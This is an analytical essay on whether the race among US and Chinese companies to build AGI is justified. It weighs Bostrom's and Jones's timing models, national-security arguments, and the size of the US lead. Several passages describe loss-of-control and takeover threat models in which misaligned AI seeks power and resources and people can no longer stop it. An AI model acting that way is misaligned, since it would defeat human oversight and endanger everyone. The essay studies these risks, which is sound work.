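# Is the race to build artificial general intelligence justified?

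## What the race is and what justifying it would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled people. A few large companies in the United States and China are competing to build it, and governments increasingly treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Many of the people in charge expect great good from the technology and also fear it. One of them is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he also listed its dangers, including bioterrorism, economic disruption and the loss of control over AI systems.

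### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as a system that pursues complex goals on its own over long periods and is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, from mathematics to literature. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defined it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in the essay *Keep the Future Human*). A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. A system might do most paid work better than the people who now do it and still write worse novels than the best novelists. One without a body might match the best humans in every cognitive domain and still fail OpenAI's test, because much valuable work is physical.

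The dispute has practical consequences. AI is overtaking people in one domain after another, so there may never be a day when everyone agrees that AGI has arrived. A rule such as "no AGI until it is safe" would therefore need its own threshold for what counts as AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid this problem by focusing on power. For them, a race can aim at any AI strong enough to give a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The most obvious candidate would be superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual tasks.

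Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is narrower than safety, since a perfectly aligned system will also serve a user with terrible intentions. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. At worst, it could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The cause researchers discuss most is misalignment. A system with the wrong goals may seek power and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe a slower way to lose control, in which every system does what its user asks, but competition drives people to hand over more and more decisions until they cannot take them back.

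Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that it was starting to happen at Anthropic and across the industry, and that it had been the main cause of a sharp acceleration since about that summer. Recursive self-improvement could shorten the time available for safety work and turn a small lead in the race into a large one.

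### Who is racing, and how close they are

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the word "race" only for actors who make their decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI before others. Such an actor avoids any rule that would slow its own work and tries to slow its competitors. A company that would build at the same speed without rivals is not racing in this sense, however fast it builds. In 2025 the two philosophers doubted that a race to AGI had begun, despite the rhetoric. By November 2026 Amodei was using the word for what his own company and its competitors were doing.

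The potential rewards of AGI explain much of the pressure to race. According to Keep the Future Human, a long essay against building AGI, companies want AGI rather than just better software because it could replace workers one for one. Labour costs make up a substantial part of the roughly $100 trillion world economy, so even a fraction of them would come to trillions of dollars a year. Governments cite science and growth, and their military planners also worry that the first country to reach AGI might gain an advantage nobody could overcome.

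The American frontier companies, meaning those that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. On the Chinese side, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* distinguishes the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance from start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is another start-up. Most of the Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download.

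*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He has an interest in the answer, so an outside measure is useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. Epoch AI's scores for models released in the first half of 2026 show where the field stood by June.

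| Developer | Model and release | Score | Earlier rival with at least that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.3 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, seven weeks before |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, two weeks before |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, four months before |
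| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, six months before |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, April 2026 | 148.9 | GPT-5, eight months before |

Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the order of models with close scores means little. Still, "a few months apart" describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google well, and roughly fits Meta. It does not fit xAI, whose April model scored below Chinese models from the same month.

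Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity tasks. These comparisons may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Epoch AI dates models by public release, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months and Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The article therefore adds two months to the American lead. A lead of six to nine months thus fits the evidence better than the upper end of Amodei's range.

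The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), however, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by only 3 per cent on benchmark scores after DeepSeek's September release, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The figure comes from a single test, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. When the leading models score close together on a test, a two-point gap can represent months of work. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a wider gap on a broader index, with late-November scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, although a recent change of method had lowered the Chinese models' relative standing somewhat.

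A lead of only months makes any delay look risky. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has argued that with China six to nine months behind, every month counts. But it is doubtful that such a short lead would give the winner a lasting advantage, unless recursive self-improvement widens the gap before the others reach AGI. There is also no agreement on how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes putting that question to people in Washington, none of whom had a clear answer.

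### A short history

Worry about AI came before the race and helped to start it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, arguing that such a powerful technology needed a leading institution that would put the general good above its own interest. Amodei began to work on AI's risks in 2016. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls wondering whether to work in the field. He concluded that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, and that a careful company could lower it for the whole industry. That reasoning led to Anthropic. Anthropic had a chance to release a model shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company waited because it was unsure it wanted to "kick off a race". Within months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft's chief executive announced that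 a race had begun.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Musk, who launched xAI a few months later. The leading laboratories carried on. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those dangers in weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

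Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The statement included no remedy, and signing it did not commit anyone to slowing down.

Governments then began to speak of a race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 a US commission on economic and security relations with China advised Congress to set up an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and that the White House's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. In September 2026 Amodei himself called on the industry to slow down, though not to stop.

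### Four questions, and to whom the answers are owed

Arguments about the race tend to conflate four questions: whether anyone should ever build AGI, whether it should come soon, whether building it in competition is defensible, and who is entitled to decide.

Someone can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Keep the Future Human comes close to answering no to the first, arguing that no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence and that new medicines and materials may not need AGI. Someone who does want AGI eventually still has to weigh the people whom an earlier cure would save against the safety work that a later date would allow. A person can also want AGI within a few years and think a race is the worst way to get it, because rivals under pressure cut corners. Even if the gamble has good odds, the people building AGI may not have the right to decide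 to take it if most of the stakes belong to others.

People often use a familiar argument about one of these questions as if it answered another. "If we don't build it, someone else will" may excuse a single company for taking part, but it gives no reason to think that AGI should exist. The prospect of curing cancer is a reason to build something, and perhaps to hurry, but it does not show that several companies should do so at the same time, in competition with one another.

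Amodei objects to the way people usually put the first question because it treats the chance of disaster from AI as fixed. He writes that the chance depends on safeguards, careful training and a willingness to hold a model back, so he asks *how* to build AI as well as *whether* to build it. That seems right, but it makes the question about competition more important, because a company that fears falling behind is not free to choose how it builds. Amodei grants that commercial competition can erode safety standards, but he thinks the example of responsible companies can counteract this.

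Whether the race is justified also depends on whose interests count. For a company's shareholders, it may be enough that expected profits exceed expected losses. A state will judge the race by its own security and prosperity. For humanity at large, which includes people who own no shares and live in neither country, the race is justified only if the world does better with it than without it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's interest from the more demanding claim that the nation morally ought to race, which requires its victory to be much better for the world. They reject both claims, but a reader who accepts the first would still need a separate argument for the second.

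An example shows how wide the gap between these standards can be. Suppose that two companies are each about to release a more powerful model, and each can either spend three months on extra safety tests or skip them. Each does better by skipping whatever the other does, because skipping wins customers if the other company tests and avoids losing them if it doesn't. So both skip, neither gains on the other, and everyone lives with two poorly tested systems. Both companies would have preferred that both test. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It depends on each company fearing lost ground more than the harm its own model might do. If the danger is large enough, skipping the tests is against a company's own interests.

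### Five positions

Some people want to build AGI soon because they believe it could prevent deaths that will occur each year it is delayed. Others believe the United States and its allies must build it before China because the winner may be able to dominate the loser. Anthropic wrote in an essay on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead. Others want careful companies to stay in front so that they can set safety standards that others will copy, which Amodei calls a race to the top. Advocates of pacing would limit how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. Advocates of a moratorium would halt development until someone has shown that it is safe to continue.

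One person can hold several of these views. As of 2026, Amodei wants careful companies to lead, democracies to be ahead of China, and the whole field to slow down. He admits that these goals are in tension, because a careful company has more influence when it leads, but leading also speeds up everyone else.

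## The case for building AGI soon: the cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and disease. If AGI could cure those diseases and reverse ageing, then with each year of delay more people would die whom it might have saved. People who want AGI soon therefore deny that waiting is the safe choice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes their case most carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper surprised many readers because Bostrom had spent much of his career warning that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and he has not withdrawn the warning.

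In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that it is a form of murder to let people die by blocking AI that would have saved them. He sees technology as the lasting source of growth, and growth as the source of most improvements in human life. He also rejects the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe, because he thinks it would have prevented almost all past progress.

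Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* debated a milder form of that charge. One held that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. Another answered that delaying a cure only withholds a benefit, and that the disease causes the harm. The first then compared a government that halts AI research to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. But AGI may put everyone at risk, while an operation endangers only the patient, so a government that halts the research might be protecting people as well as depriving them. Whether it protects them more than it deprives them depends on the size of the risk.

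### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building AGI to risky surgery, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette that opponents often invoke. Without surgery, a patient with advanced heart disease may have months to live, with a small chance of dying each day. The operation could kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many years. Similarly, if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will die, most within a few decades.

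Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years without superintelligence. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below 97 per cent.

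The general rule follows from the fact that, at a constant yearly risk of death, life expectancy is one divided by that risk. Let m0 be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m1 the risk after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after. Launching raises expected lifetime wellbeing if

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

The result does not depend on people living for centuries. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent. If life were also twice as good, it would be 67 per cent.

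A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* showed why its limit of 97 per cent sounds absurd. A footnote allows x to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each would break even, though almost everyone would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that the rule shows only whether a launch raises average life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. He added that deliberately killing part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the numbers match. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it also means that the arithmetic cannot settle whether to launch.

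### How long to wait

The real choice also includes launching later, after more safety research. A simplified version of the problem brings out the trade-off. Suppose that all anyone wants is to be alive when superintelligence arrives and to survive its arrival. Let m be the yearly hazard of waiting, p0 the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r the yearly rate at which safety work cuts that risk. The chance of surviving both the wait and a launch after t years is

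e^(−mt) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))

Waiting lowers the chance that a person alive today survives until launch, but raises the chance that the launch goes well. If people die at a rate m and the launch risk p shrinks at a proportional rate r, a little more waiting improves the odds of a good launch at a rate of r·p, while deaths before launch reduce the expected benefit at a rate of m·(1 − p). The two rates are equal when p is m/(m + r), so that is the best risk at which to launch. If today's risk is already lower, waiting does more harm than good.

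In one example, a person's annual risk of death, m, is 2.5 per cent, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life. AGI built now would have a 50 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and safety work cuts that risk by 10 per cent a year. The best wait is then about 9 years, when the risk from AGI has fallen to 20 per cent. If only humanity's survival counts, m instead measures the annual chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, the best wait is about 39 years, when the risk from AGI is about 1 per cent.

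An earlier model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, balances the same two dangers. In it, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as a year of background danger lowers the chance of survival. The model also shows why governments might launch too early for everyone else's good. A government that cared only about its own survival, and saw a 1 per cent chance each year of an enemy destroying it, would launch at a risk of 9 per cent, about nine times the level that is best for humanity's survival.

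Bostrom's full model also counts the years people live before the launch, and he varies how much later years are worth. The table gives his best waiting times if a launch today carried a 50 per cent risk. Each row after the first adds an assumption to the row above it.

| Assumption | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
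| Each later year counts 3% less | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years are worth gradually less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The last row allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, so Bostrom uses a health economics estimate of how quickly extra years lose value. This changes the result only modestly, and with risk falling 10 per cent a year, the more cautious planner still launches at a risk of 21 per cent.

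When safety work makes good progress, the best wait hardly depends on these value judgements. When progress is slow, the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years, because a year of research removes only half a percentage point of risk while 2.5 per cent of people in the model die. Waiting is then only slightly better or worse than not waiting, so a small change in values is enough to reverse the choice. Bostrom's conclusion is also hardest to accept in the left-hand column, where the best choice in two of the four rows is to build AGI today with an even chance that it kills everyone.

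### Reaching AGI fast, then pausing

These calculations assume that AGI is ready to launch. Bostrom then separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers could study the real system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year before AGI. It then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months of the pause and 25 per cent a year for the next year, before progress slows. The first 1.3 years of the pause would cut the risk almost in half. The same reduction would take six years at 10 per cent a year.

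Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 20 per cent, and safety work cuts that risk by 10 per cent a year until AGI arrives. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause lasts less than four months. If someone can, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. At a starting risk of 80 per cent, hurrying no longer helps, and the best pause is three years.

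He also considers what happens if nobody knows the starting risk and researchers can run imperfect safety tests during the pause. The best plan is then to launch quickly if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. In the scenario with AGI five years away, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15 to about 12 per cent. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing and able to delay the launch after a bad result.

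The advice to hurry depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has measured. The numbers are Bostrom's guesses, although the idea behind them is plausible and resembles Amodei's view that researchers in 2023 could have learned little from weak models. The advice also assumes that the danger comes at launch and that getting to AGI is safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models when an AI laboratory should pause, drops that assumption. In its model, each step up in capability carries its own danger, and existing systems pose a continuing danger. Developing further can make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects, but that research comes too late to make the earlier steps safer.

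Competition is a more immediate problem for the plan, because a pause of 1.3 years is far longer than any company's or country's lead in the present race. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, partly because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he admits that fierce competition leaves little room for it. He suggests that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres are idle. His argument supports building AGI soon, but a race could produce AGI quickly and then prevent the pause that makes the speed worthwhile.

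Bostrom also warns that, among other dangers, a pause could move work to less cooperative countries, push AI towards destructive uses by exempting the military, or turn from a temporary halt into a permanent ban. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Growth against extinction

Many supporters of rapid development stress prosperity more than medicine. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk higher incomes could justify. In his basic model, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a fixed chance of ending humanity. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000.

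Suppose a year of life is worth six times consumption, and a year of running AI brings a gain of 10 per cent of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent of consumption, so society should switch the AI off at once. If the risk is 1 per cent, the expected loss is only 6 per cent and running the AI is worth it. As people get richer, though, each year of life becomes more valuable to them in money terms. At 1 per cent risk, the best time to stop is when a year of life is worth ten times consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

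How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person each time their consumption doubles, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If it is worth a quarter as much after each doubling, society should run the AI for only four and a half years, with a 4 per cent total risk of extinction and a 57 per cent rise in consumption. Economists use both assumptions, and Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", so the model cannot determine how much risk to take, though it does show how easily the answer changes with the assumptions.

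Under the more cautious assumption, even unlimited wealth has a limited value. On Jones's scale, life at today's American consumption scores 6 and life with infinite consumption scores 7, so a single gamble on infinite wealth would be worth taking only if the risk of extinction were below one in seven. Longer life is different because, Jones writes, the gains are "in the same units" as the risk. A person who already has plenty may care much more about living another 40 years than about gaining a second fortune. In his model, large risks can become acceptable again if AI greatly reduces mortality, so the case for accepting a high risk depends far more on medicine than on economic growth.

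Jones's basic model also leaves out growth without AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a follow-up to Jones, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. In one case, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, society should no longer run it at all. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that would cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. Depending on the assumptions, the pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.27 per cent or lowers it by around 0.4 per cent. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption loses value slowly as people get richer, and either the planner discounts the future little or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk.

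### Testing the premises

Bostrom's timing model makes delay look deadlier than it is. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant risk of death, he has to assume that 2.5 per cent of people, or about 200 million, die every year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The real death rate is lower at first because most people are not yet old. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent in the simplified formula, the best wait in his example rises from 9 years to about 19, and the risk at launch falls from 20 per cent to 7 per cent. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best wait would be somewhat shorter than 19 years, but still well above 9. The error does not affect the 97 per cent rule, which uses only average lifespans.

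The best time to launch also depends on the 1,400-year figure, which Bostrom told commenters he had chosen somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate a point. A smaller gain would still justify a launch at fairly high risk if the only alternative were never to launch, as the 33 per cent limit shows, but it would make waiting much more attractive. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's basic formula gives a best wait of eight months if success brings 1,400 years, and almost 11 years if it brings only 60 years.

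Medical progress without AGI would also make delay less deadly. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90 per cent. People could then wait 50 years for AGI with less risk of dying than they now face in 10. In one of his scenarios, AGI is available today with an 80 per cent risk, and the best pause is about six years. If ordinary medicine had already cut death rates to the level he hopes for from superintelligence, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 with a lower discount rate. One commenter complained that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely a treatment like this is. The complaint is justified, because a good chance of one could lengthen the best pause by decades.

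People also have different stakes, which averages obscure. In the simplified formula, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, someone with eight years left to live would want to launch today. Someone with 60 years left would wait more than 12 years, until the risk was 14 per cent. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want AGI sooner than the young and healthy. So do the poor, who have less to lose and more to gain. He argues that a society which gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore move faster.

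Bostrom rejects the objection that a person who dies at 80 has had a full life, while a child killed by a failed launch has not. He argues that old age seems unappealing mainly when it comes with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, he notes, old people put a high value on staying alive. In one study, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over said they would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

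All of this assumes that the benefits reach everyone. If only a rich minority got the new medicine, average life expectancy could still rise enough to pass Bostrom's test, while everyone else bore the risk and gained nothing. The models also leave out outcomes worse than death, in which people would survive but wish that AGI had not been built. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that AI which obeyed a few powerful people could keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

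### Whether future people count

The surgery comparison also leaves out future generations. A patient's death during surgery does not kill his descendants, but human extinction would prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom omits these generations deliberately because he adopts a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count as well.

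In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view and found that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. If civilisation could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth as much as 10 million years of civilisation. The few decades at issue in the AGI debate are negligible by comparison.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of using the person-affecting view as a "deniability clause" that lets him publish a case for rushing and, if anyone objects, say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for choosing to publish that analysis now and leaving the impersonal one for later. He also doubts that Bostrom's model reflects what living people want. He expects that most people would refuse even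 a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. And he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Bostrom has answered similar criticisms in the comments on his paper. He says that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct, and that the paper is not his overall verdict. He sees the view as one part of a more plausible mixture, and thinks it useful to examine the parts one at a time. He also points out that his earlier papers took the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions. Examining one view at a time is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but readers could easily misread the paper in the way Häggström fears, because it states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. That is true at most for someone who ignores future generations.

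Commenters disagree about how much people care about future generations. One argued that most people care mainly about themselves and their living relatives, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would be horrified by the prospect of human extinction, even if everyone now alive could live out a happy life. The second commenter added that if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's reasoning, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

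Even modest concern for later generations changes the answer. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years. People in the model then expect to live another 1,008 years rather than 1,120, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

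## The case for building AGI before a rival country does

Bostrom uses his models to work out when humanity as a whole should build AGI, but governments also care who builds it. If the first country with AGI could dominate the others, a country that waited for better safety research might end up at the mercy of one that did not.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this argument, reduce it to four premises:

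1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

The argument rests mainly on the premise that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. AGI might automate most labour, including scientific research. That country's economy and technology would then advance faster than everyone else's, and military superiority would follow. If AGI only made the country richer, losing the race would be much less frightening, because the losers could catch up later or join forces against the winner.

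Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In September 2026, President Trump dismissed calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", as Chen reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. By November he sounded less sure. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs quotes him as saying that superintelligence "may be too super" and promising "joint guardrails" after a meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

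Some people want a lead partly for safety. In its essay on 2028, Anthropic prefers a commanding lead for the democracies to a close race, which it considers destabilising. Amodei, whom Qian quotes, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, so a larger lead now would give them "breathing room" to be careful later. That works only if the leader is willing to give up part of its lead when the time comes, and a government that fears its rival will always find reasons to keep it.

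### Whether a lead would be decisive

Few people in this dispute now base their argument on AGI being far away. It is much less clear that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. A decisive advantage is most plausible if there is a threshold in capability, so that a country just above it can overpower a country just below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be smoother. A country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one that had only today's systems, but not one whose systems were slightly worse than its own. A lead of six to nine months, roughly what the United States has over China, would then be decisive only if AI improved enormously in that time.

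A country also has to turn better AI into military power. Based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe doubt that any country will do so quickly. Military strength depends largely on having many drones and other weapons, and robotics has improved more slowly than software. To dominate a nuclear power, the winner would also have to neutralise its nuclear weapons. The economic advantage may be slow to come too. *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that this advantage goes to the country that first spreads AI through its industries, regardless of who builds the best model.

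Leads are also hard to keep, partly because a rival could steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model itself. Security researchers rate AI companies on a five-level scale, and only a company at the top level could withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the companies at level two or three and doubt that a few months of work could raise them to four or five.

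A developer can copy a stronger model without breaking in. In distillation, it uses public access to put huge numbers of questions to the model, then trains its own model on the answers. 80,000 Hours reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. According to ChinaTalk's account of an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them 13 months ahead, but distillation cuts that lead by about half.

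American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic's early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But ChinaTalk points out that the code a model writes and the actions it takes remain visible, and that a grey market resells access to Claude. Rivals can also learn from an announcement alone. Several companies released reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one, o1. Epoch AI also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months.

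People who expect a decisive advantage can reply that recursive self-improvement would happen faster than this copying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and if people lose control, no country has the advantage. That is a good reason to fear rapid self-improvement, but it does not show that a country that kept control would gain little. A decisive advantage is therefore possible, but far from the near-certainty that Aschenbrenner described.

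A country that expects to lose the race might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi writes that a state facing a rival's superintelligence cannot know what is coming, but knows that acting later may be too late. The more convincing the claim that AGI would let one country dominate, the more reason a nuclear-armed rival has to stop the leader by force, which is a problem for anyone who uses that claim to justify racing.

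### What China is trying to do

In 2025 most of the evidence suggested that China was not racing to AGI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a government more interested in industrial uses of AI than in AGI. Beijing wanted AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, from farming to robotics. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the Chinese strategy "fast follow". Under this strategy, China would accept models one or two years behind America's for about a decade while it learned to make better chips, and try to win by putting AI into factories, drones and weapons sooner. In May 2026, DT Next's *Smart supremacy*, an opinion article from Shanghai, said that most Chinese policymakers still did not expect superintelligence any time soon.

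Chinese companies, however, have openly said that they want AGI. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in developing AGI. It also reported that Zhipu would spend money from its stock market listing on the same goal. In July, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie told staff that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions.

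The Chinese government's position is less clear. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, and in the same speech criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, a veiled reference to American chip restrictions. In September a senior official described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. Two months later an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that the article did not call for slowing down and that some readers took it as the journal's own view. His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

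The evidence suggests that China's leading companies want AGI and that its government does not want to fall behind. Little so far suggests that the government expects the first country to reach AGI to dominate the rest, the belief that would make it race in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense. It might also lack the means to race. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models as saying that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

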